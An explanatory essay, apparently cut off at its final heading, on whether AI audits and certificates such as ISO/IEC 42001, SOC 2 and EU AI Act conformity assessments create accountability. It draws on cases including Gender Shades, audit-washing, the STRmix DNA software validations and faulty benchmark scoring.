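# Do AI Audits and Certificates Create Accountability, and What Happens When Standards Are Not Met?

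## What audits, certificates and accountability are

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, and reports whether it meets stated expectations. The practice drew wide notice in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. New York City has since begun to require audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union has begun to require them for the largest online platforms. Law firms and consultancies sell audits. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a named standard. Companies show audits and certificates to customers and regulators as evidence that their systems are safe, fair or lawful.

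Evidence from an audit or certificate can be accurate and still change nothing. Whether anyone is held accountable for a faulty system depends on what question the examiner set out to answer, who read the result, and whether that reader had the power to act on it.

### Audit, evaluation, assurance, certification, accreditation

A hypothetical example shows how an evaluation differs from an audit. A company sells software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. It runs the software on 10,000 scans that doctors have already labelled and finds that the software misses 4% of the pneumonia cases. This is an *evaluation*, which measures the error rate without judging whether 4% is good enough. A hospital then requires that the software miss no more than 5% of cases in any age group. An examiner who had no part in building the software tests it on each age group and reports that it misses 11% of cases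 among patients over 80. This test against the hospital's requirement is an *audit*, and the software fails it.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same line. An assessment counts as an audit if the assessor is separate from the engineering team, the target is a specific system or dataset, somebody has stated what to expect of it, and the aim is to hold someone to account. Many academic papers on fairness don't qualify because they discuss fairness in the abstract. Official usage is looser. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats audits, risk assessments and pre-release certifications as types of evaluation.

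*Assurance* is justified confidence in a claim. The hospital's purchasing board has assurance about the X-ray software if it has read a competent audit and knows who did it. A sales brochure might make the board just as confident, but wouldn't justify that confidence.

*Certification* is the issuing of a certificate. The X-ray company might obtain one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate would cover the company's processes, so it could hold one while its software still missed 11% of pneumonias in the very old.

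*Accreditation* is official recognition that a certifying or auditing body is competent and impartial. The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that member states designate "notified bodies", which in certain cases check a high-risk system's documentation and development procedures before it goes on sale. This check is a type of *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. If the X-ray company needed one, the state would vouch for the notified body, which would then vouch for the software.

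### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a business tie to the company. In manufacturing this is usually a customer inspecting a supplier, while writers on AI often mean a consultant hired by the company. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent organisation. The certification trade calls an auditor a third party even when the audited company pays for the audit, but some AI researchers reserve the term for auditors who have no contract with the company.

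Papers also disagree on whether a hired audit firm is "internal" or "external". Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract internal, including the independent auditors whom platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act. Verma and colleagues reserve "internal" for the company's own team and count audit firms and notified bodies as external. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, warn that without shared standards, a claim that a product has been audited is hard to interpret. It is more useful to ask who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the company could have blocked the report's publication, than whether the audit was internal or external.

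Some auditors work without asking the company's permission. Academics query a system as ordinary customers, and civil-society groups file public records requests. Reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, collected data that volunteers donated from their own Facebook feeds. These auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they usually cannot see training data or internal documents. The company can also ignore them, dispute their methods or retaliate. Auditors with a contract tend to see more, and earlier, but their client may narrow the scope or keep the findings private.

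### What accountability requires

In everyday speech, "accountable" is a compliment, close to "responsible" or "open". The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives it a narrower meaning that one can check. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a boss or a journalist, and the obligation can be legal or informal.

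Transparency falls short of this. If the X-ray company posts its test results on a website, it is being transparent, but no particular body has to read them, and nobody can make the company explain the 11%.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions is also necessary, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction does not have to be imposed, and it can be informal. An ombudsman with no power to punish may still win redress, and bad publicity can end a career. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this account to AI and adds a last step, updating the system, because people affected by a harmful system need it to behave better in future more than they need someone punished for past harm.

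In Bovens's example, national audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency. An AI auditor likewise supplies information and often a judgement, but consequences have to come from someone else, such as a regulator, a court, a customer who cancels, or an executive who wants to avoid bad publicity.

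### Five conditions

For an audit to make a company answer for a faulty system, then, a good deal has to go right:

1. The standard tracks what matters. A system that fails people also fails the test.
2. The auditor can see whether the system meets the standard.
3. If it does not, the auditor says so.
4. Someone with power over the company learns of it.
5. That person acts.

Such a chain can fail often even when each condition usually holds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Making one condition certain, say by giving the auditor complete access, raises that chance only to 41%. If each condition held 95% of the time, it would be 77%.

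Real links are not independent, and this affects how often the whole chain holds. If all five links break in the same fifth of cases, the chain holds 80% of the time. If each link breaks in a different fifth, the chain never holds. Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones did.

Links fail together partly because one party often controls several of them. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its tools. Birhane and colleagues report that HireVue defined both the scope of the audit and the extent of its impact. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator.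 Later links in the chain can also influence earlier ones. A company that expects a regulator to act on bad findings has a reason to fix the system before the audit.

### A chain that held: Gender Shades

The best-documented success in AI auditing concerned software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. It first examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin, so a product could score well on them and still do badly on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a more balanced set from portraits of members of parliament in six countries, and graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

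The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that the gaps widened when sex and skin type were combined. Testing by only one of them would have hidden much of the disparity.

The audit did well on the first condition within a narrow field, because its measure identified exactly the people the products failed. Access was easy because the companies sold the software to any developer who wanted to send it photographs. The auditors had no obligations to the companies and named them. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, before publication, and the *New York Times* reported the story in February 2018.

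IBM then released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the gap between the groups each product served worst and best.

| Company | Gap in error rates, May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap, August 2018 (percentage points) |
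|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. This is probably strong evidence that naming companies works, but the comparison was not an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. Naming several rivals at once may also have mattered, because none of them would want to be the one that had not fixed the problem.

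The repeat test was also useful as a check on IBM's own results. IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident.

No regulator ordered any of these changes and no court imposed a fine. The press and the public served as what Bovens calls the forum, and the consequence was embarrassment. This was enough to get the fault the audit had measured fixed, but not related faults. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, which was to check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

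Larger changes came later. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, reports that IBM has stopped making facial recognition and analysis software and that Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification. The companies also limited sales to police, to varying degrees. It is hard to say how much of this the audit caused, because the police commitments followed the murder of George Floyd and the protests of 2020.

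### Why most audits go no further

Gender Shades is famous partly because it is unusual. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them by what they examined. Most of the audits examined products, models or algorithms. Some examined datasets, and a few examined a whole "ecosystem", such as a child-welfare agency's prediction tool and the caseworkers and families it affects. The rest of the studies were commentary on auditing itself. The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of abstracts for product and model audits, 9% for data audits and a third for ecosystem audits.

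The paper also examines audits from outside universities, by law firms, consultancies, corporate auditors, journalists, civil society and government, and finds that only a subset led to the outcomes the auditors wanted. Journalists had the strongest record. Their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, and led to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. Civil-society groups won in court, including an injunction that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in Idaho against an algorithm's cuts to welfare benefits for people with developmental disabilities. The UK's data protection regulator, which can punish as well as audit, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear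 or unstated, partly because their work is confidential.

Technical quality does little to explain which audits worked. Academic auditors often measured more carefully than anyone else, but they usually aimed to publish and seldom told a named company what to change. The audits that worked tended to make specific demands of a named target and to have an ally who could press those demands, such as a newspaper, a litigant or an agency with legal powers. Birhane and colleagues judge that these features mattered more than whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after release. Academics put most of their effort into the second and third of the five conditions, and their audits tended to fall short on the fourth and fifth.

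The survey can't be used to calculate a success rate, because effects are hard to trace and may take years to appear, and the researchers counted even media coverage as an impact. They also chose prominent organisations to represent each field outside academia. For journalism they chose ProPublica and The Markup, which makes journalism look better in a comparison with 341 academic papers of every sort.

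### Audit-washing

An audit with no consequences may still be useful to the audited company. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) argue that as long as the word "audit" stays vague and auditors lack independence, auditing risks becoming "audit washing", the use of a weak or irrelevant audit to make a system look accountable. NTIA credits them with coining the term, which is modeled on "greenwashing". They argue that a bad audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and may even excuse harm. They propose specifying who conducts the audit, what part of the system they examine, why, and by what method and standard.

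The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a case in which the first condition failed. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. These assessments measure the company against its own goals rather than an external standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Because the goals were Google's own, an assessor could have done the job properly and still produced a clean report.

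Facebook's civil rights audit was public and critical, but neither the auditors nor the civil rights groups that had asked for it could make the company comply. Under pressure from Congress and those groups, Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their harsh 89-page final report, published in July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". The press covered the report widely. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund paper treats the episode as a warning about audit-washing, which is a little unfair to the auditors, who hid nothing.

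## What an AI certificate attests and how it is lost

Facebook's auditors published a long report, but buyers of AI products usually get much less to read. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows five badges: SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701, ISO 42001 and STAR Level One. The STAR badge records a self-assessment. The other four concern security, privacy and management. None of the five measures how often ChatGPT gives false or harmful answers.

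The table compares two of these, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, with the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | SOC 2 report | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | Controls that protect a service and its data | A particular AI system |
| Examiner | A certification body that the company hires | An accounting firm that the company hires | The provider itself or, for some systems, a notified body |
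| Period | Three years, with an audit every year | One date (Type I) or a period of months (Type II) | Before sale, and again after a substantial change |
| Output | A certificate | An opinion and a detailed report, usually confidential | A declaration of conformity and a CE mark |

### SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. An accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as the procedure for cancelling a departing employee's passwords. The firm judges the controls on security, which is compulsory, and on any of four other criteria the company chooses to include: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

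In a Type I report, the accountants give an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period. A company with a good password procedure that it kept forgetting to follow might do well in a Type I examination but badly in a Type II.

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type II report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and four of the five criteria. It omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This is the criterion closest to the quality of a system's output, although accountants developed it for conventional software. Coverage also varies by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products. Six are covered by SOC 2 and by both ISO certificates for security and privacy, while the other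 two are covered by only two of the three.

A SOC 2 report isn't a certificate, so nobody can revoke it. If a control failed, the accountants list the exception, and if the failures were serious, they qualify their opinion. A customer has to read the report to find out, and OpenAI shares its report only with customers who have a portal account.

### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

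Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose X-ray software misses 11% of pneumonias in patients over 80, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It hires a certification body, which must follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces much of both in its checklist for assessing certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

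The company first proposes a scope, which lists the activities and products that the certificate will cover. Schellman, a US certification body, explains that organisations usually choose the services they sell, because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate. The X-ray company could include its hospital software and leave out the AI tool it uses to sort job applications. The certifier must check that the scope covers all the significant processes and risks of the AI systems concerned, so the company cannot leave out the awkward parts of its main product.

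Next the company assesses its risks and chooses controls to deal with them. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, but the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. The company records its choices in a *statement of applicability* and justifies any controls it leaves out. One control might be to test the software separately on each age group. If the company never thought about age, the certifier ought to notice, because it has to ensure that the client has identified the controls it needs. Whether it does may depend on how much the auditors know about chest X-rays.

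The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, observe them at work and read records to check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

Auditors see only a sample of the evidence. At the closing meeting they must tell the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and they must include a disclaimer saying so in their report. The company knows when they are coming, can object to individual auditors, and normally provides a guide to accompany each of them. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company needs to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead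 until the company arranges access. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a *surveillance audit*, which need not cover the whole management system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit in the third year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

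Between visits, the company must tell the certifier about anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, new managers and major changes to the management system, but not a new AI model. The X-ray company could replace its software a week after the audit and keep its certificate, if it followed its own procedure for doing so.

ISO/IEC 42006 deals mostly with certifiers' independence and skills. Certifiers may not perform internal audits for their certification clients or advise them on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not outsource certification audits, and they need insurance or similar cover in proportion to the client's turnover. An auditor must have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training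 in auditing. A team leader needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

One year of AI experience is a low requirement for someone who must judge whether a developer of advanced models has identified the right risks. The rules partly compensate by requiring the team as a whole to have competence in the client's technical field, which the certifier defines.

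### What appears on the certificate

The certification body A-LIGN issued *Certificate of Registration* (2025), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. The certificate applies to the company's AI management system "as defined by the scope". It lists a certificate number, an issue date of 21 October 2025 and an expiry date of 21 October 2028, and it cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025.

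Under the rules for certifiers, a certificate must identify the client, its location, the standard, the scope, the certifier and the relevant dates. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the version of the statement of applicability and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. A buyer can learn from these items which organisation passed, for which activities and until when. The certifier does not have to include anything about how a model behaves, such as its error rates, the tests the company ran and their results, or the groups of people for whom the software works badly. The statement of applicability would be more useful to a buyer because it lists the controls, but the certificate only has to give its version number.

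Sometimes a buyer needs other documents just to understand a certificate's scope. A quality-management certificate for cloud services from Google (2026), which is separate from its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, refers readers to extracts for details of products and locations, and to Google's own implementation manual for the limits of the management system.

AI developers describe their certificates more broadly. Anthropic (2025), which Schellman certified, called its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "independent validation" of a framework for identifying and reducing risks. It said the framework includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a procedure for such tests and follows it. But the standard does not require the auditor to test Anthropic's models, so the certificate is not evidence that the models passed those tests.

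OpenAI says its management system covers its consumer and business products and models. This wide scope means only that the company's procedures apply to many products. A certificate also does not pass from a supplier to its customers. AWS tells its customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", so a hospital that built a diagnostic tool on certified Amazon services would still have an uncertified management system.

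### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the product itself. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider will have to show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. These requirements relate more directly to outcomes than those of ISO/IEC 42001, but they are general. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so it does not settle whether a system may miss 11% of pneumonias in the very old.

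Verma and colleagues explain that under the Act, the provider also registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches a CE mark. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies with EU law, not a public authority's approval.

Article 43 of the Act determines who checks a system. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that sort job applicants, grade students or assess creditworthiness, the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality-management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements and that it developed the system as the documentation describes. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do the same if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI in products already covered by EU safety law goes through the procedure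 for that product. The X-ray software would probably count as a medical device that needs a notified body.

Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies by saying that they also evaluate systems for employment, education and law enforcement. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) describe the Act more accurately in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, where they write that it requires a notified body for "some applications".

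A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the Act has stronger powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. The notified body can examine the provider's training and testing data, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Self-assessment has no such safeguard, and a buyer who sees only the CE mark may not know which procedure the provider used.

Because the Act's requirements are general, much depends on *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission asks European standards bodies to write. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that regulators assume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

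This gives the writers of standards considerable power. If a harmonised standard on accuracy required separate results for each age group, the X-ray company would have to address its 11%. If the standard required only an average, the company could meet it and be presumed to comply with the law, even though the standard would fail the first of the five conditions, that it tracks what matters.

The Commission originally asked the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, contacted the Commission about how these bodies work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Until the Official Journal carries a reference to a standard, a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

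The Commission gave the late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems that fall under EU product legislation, which would include the X-ray software. No provider has to complete a high-risk assessment under the Act yet, so there is no record of how often the procedure catches a faulty system.

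### When a company falls short

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who finds that a company has not met a requirement records a *nonconformity*. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and *minor* if it does not. Suppose the X-ray company's procedures require a test on each age group before every release. The auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity if the records for one release out of ten were missing, and a major one if the company had never run the tests. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can also amount to a major one.

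In a third, more troubling scenario, the company runs the tests and finds that the software misses 11% of cases in patients over 80. A manager with the authority to accept that risk does so and records the decision. The auditor might then find no nonconformity.

The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause of a nonconformity or how to fix it. The company has to analyse the cause and propose a *correction*, which deals with the immediate problem, and a *corrective action*, which stops it from happening again. If a test was missed, for example, the correction is to run it, and the corrective action is to change the release process so that nobody can skip it. If the nonconformity is minor, the certifier can grant the certificate once it has accepted the company's plan. If it is major, the certifier must first verify the fix, and it must repeat stage 2 if it cannot do so within six months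 of the end of stage 2.

For a company that already has a certificate, the next step is suspension. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or if the company does not allow the regular audits. The company can also request a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the company does not solve the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope. After a withdrawal, the company must stop using the certificate in its advertising. It can appeal to people who took no part in the audit or the decision.

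Outsiders can easily miss a reduction in a certificate's scope. The company has to amend its advertising, but it can still truthfully call itself certified, even if the certifier has removed the one product a hospital uses.

Outsiders see little of this. The certifier gives its audit report to the company and must keep almost everything else confidential. If the auditors find an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, the rules require them to inform the client and, if possible, the certification body. The rules do not require them to inform a regulator or the people in danger. Unless the law or the certification rules require disclosure, the certifier needs the client's written consent to share information about the client. An auditor can therefore report a problem, which meets the third of the five conditions, while the fourth fails because nobody with power over the company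 hears about it.

A customer can ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid, and the certifier normally has to answer. It does not have to announce a suspension or give the reasons for one. A customer's copy of a suspended certificate would still show the original expiry date. Google directs customers to IAF CertSearch, an online database of accredited certificates. In another public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry with a date and a general description of the standard, but no scope or audit results.

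AWS could publicise its clean surveillance audit, but the certification rules do not require a company to publicise a bad one. Published results are therefore likely to be better than average. For the same reason, a lack of news about suspended or withdrawn AI certificates would be weak evidence that certified companies rarely fail.

If a system no longer meets the AI Act's requirements, a notified body can suspend or withdraw the system's certificate, and it must then inform the national authority responsible for notified bodies. A private certifier has no such duty to inform. Regulators can also issue orders and fines. A provider that assessed itself has no outside certificate to lose, so a regulator, a customer or an injured person has to discover the fault some other way.

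### Are process standards worth having?

The best argument for a management-system standard is that many AI developers keep poor records. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. Auditors then cannot tell where data came from or whether anyone checked it. To earn and keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company has to write down its risks, its controls and who is responsible for them, and show its records to an outside auditor every year.

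This is useful when something goes wrong. If an 85-year-old patient dies after the software misses a pneumonia, good records would show who approved the release and whether they knew about the 11%. Without those records, it is hard to make anyone justify the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant parts of the management system. A good process also applies to the next version of the software, whereas a test result may be out of date as soon as the company changes the model.

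A company can follow its procedures faithfully and still sell bad software. Auditors check the company partly against its own objectives, so modest objectives are easier to meet. Google's privacy assessments for the FTC had the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42006 limits the problem by requiring the certifier to also consider whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, but this depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. In their analysis of online platform audits, Terzis and colleagues warn that the habits of traditional auditors may displace more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. The same concern applies to AI certification, where three information-security audits can qualify someone to lead an AI audit.

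The records are useful, but they make a company accountable only if outsiders can obtain them and act on them, and the certification rules give outsiders no right to do either. For a hospital choosing X-ray software, the certificate is a poor substitute for the miss rate in each age group. ISO treats product certification separately. In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) notes that an AI management certificate can form part of a product-certification scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme could require the X-ray company's software to pass an accuracy test on patients over 80.

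## Why passing a checklist may not show that a system is safe

A certification scheme that tested the X-ray software on patients over 80 would help the hospital only if the test was good. Auditors usually work from a list of requirements, and there are three ways that software that misses 11% of pneumonias in the very old could meet them all.

A checklist may omit what matters. It may not ask for the share of cases a system misses in each age group, and a management-system standard may not ask for any miss rate. Such omissions are fairly easy to spot because anyone can read the list. For example, the impact ratio that New York City requires for hiring tools compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects good employees.

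A checklist may cover the right subject too vaguely. A developer could satisfy a rule that it "shall consider" older patients just by writing a paragraph about them.

A company may also improve only what the checklist measures. Suppose the checklist requires a miss rate below 5% on a published set of scans from patients over 80. The company could tune its software to those scans until it passed, and the software might still miss 11% of cases in hospitals. Adding requirements fixes omissions in the checklist but not this problem, because the company can tune the software to those requirements too.

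### A standard for DNA software

The clearest study of vague requirements concerns *probabilistic genotyping software*, which laboratories use to judge whether a suspect contributed to a crime-scene sample containing DNA from several people. The software produces a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA result is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as it would be if an unknown person did. The analyst must first enter an estimate of how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can distort the ratio.

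STRmix is one of the two leading programs. According to its makers, 91 US laboratories use it, and it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before using such a program on real cases, a laboratory must test it on samples whose contributors it knows. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits. They were less independent than that word suggests, because each laboratory was testing software that it wanted to use, and in Colorado the developer supplied the summary and the data.

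The tests are supposed to follow ASB 018, a standard that a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. It was meant to make each laboratory find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that nobody would rely on it for the others. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. In *US v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

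Jin and colleagues collected the five reports they could find in a public repository, all on STRmix, with two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They listed every sentence in the standard that contained the word "shall", read each as leniently as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports passed. The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what the standard's writers had hoped for at each stage, from choosing the scope of the audit to reporting the results, and found that the reports fell short at every stage.

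| What the authors of the standard wanted | What the text requires | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the software together with the analyst who uses it | An evaluation of user inputs, with no detail on how | Palm Beach and Maryland entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst would not know in a real case |
| Acceptable performance defined in advance | That the laboratory "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Maryland set no figure, found false-negative rates of up to 16%, and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
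| Enough repeated tests | "Sufficient" studies | To test precision, Maryland used one sample and New York, in its later audit, used eight |
| Limits on the kinds of sample the laboratory will analyse | Nothing explicit | No laboratory set such a limit |

In New York's later audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors for 25 of the 40 samples that contained DNA from five people, and the software then wrongly excluded some true contributors. Auditors cannot detect this problem if they enter the true number. New York's report also said that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain faulty results, but the laboratory ran no experiment to test this.

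The standard also had omissions. Its definitions mention degraded DNA and genetic variants that contributors share, as relatives often do, but its requirement to test representative samples lists only the number of contributors, the proportions of the mixture and the total amount of DNA.

This study has several limitations. An assessor from an accreditation body might read the standard more strictly and reject some of the reports. The study examined only five of what are probably about 100 such reports, and the laboratories worked from a template that the developer provided. Two of the researchers, Krane and Adams, frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study also did not measure how often the software errs in real cases. But its criticism of the standard still holds, because a laboratory that wanted to do very little could cite the standard's wording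 in its defence. Three of the five reports were finished before the standard existed and already satisfied it, so it gave laboratories little reason to change.

Loose wording in a standard has a purpose, because a laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test them. Jin and colleagues argue that a standard can leave such choices to the laboratory but still require it to record them before testing. The laboratory would state which samples it intended to analyse and what result it would count as a failure, so an outsider could later check whether it had done what it said.

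### When the test itself is faulty

Requiring figures makes a standard less vague, but the figures can be wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe faults they found in their own work while checking *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to score AI models. Their method was to alter each question and see whether the model's score moved. Rewording a question should make little difference. On many benchmarks, changing its meaning so that a different answer becomes correct should make a large one. They sorted the faults into five classes:

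1. *Edits that never reached the test.* The researchers' code changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its questions in a separate file that ignored the change. On two benchmarks, this type of edit had no effect at all on what the model saw.
2. *Answers the program could not read.* A script that searched for answers in the text recognised only 44% of one model's replies and marked the other 56% wrong.
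3. *Scoring that broke the benchmark's own rules.* One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness. In fact the script had counted the stereotyped sentence as the right answer.
4. *Wrong error bars.* To estimate uncertainty, the script drew random samples of the original and altered questions separately, although each altered question belonged with its original.
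5. *A measure that did not suit the benchmark.* On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the question names a different group. The researchers' measure gave a low score for exactly this behaviour.

A regulator or buyer who saw only the final figures could not have detected any of these faults. One scoring fault appeared while the researchers were fixing another fault, and they caught it only because they inspected the raw probabilities behind the scores.

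Li and colleagues applied a six-point check to two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. Three of the ten model-benchmark pairs were ineligible, three relied on a scoring method that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The other two passed every check the researchers had built. None of the ten could earn the top grade, "confirmatory", because two of the six checks were still only proposals.

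The study is a case history, so it can't show how often other auditors make such mistakes. Its evidence for the fourth class is thin because it comes from a third model that the researchers had dropped from the main study. The age and size of the models matter less, because the faults were mostly in the researchers' code. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they find, including the wrong figure and how much the correction changed it. Adding this requirement to most standards would take little effort.

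### Decoupling and ritual

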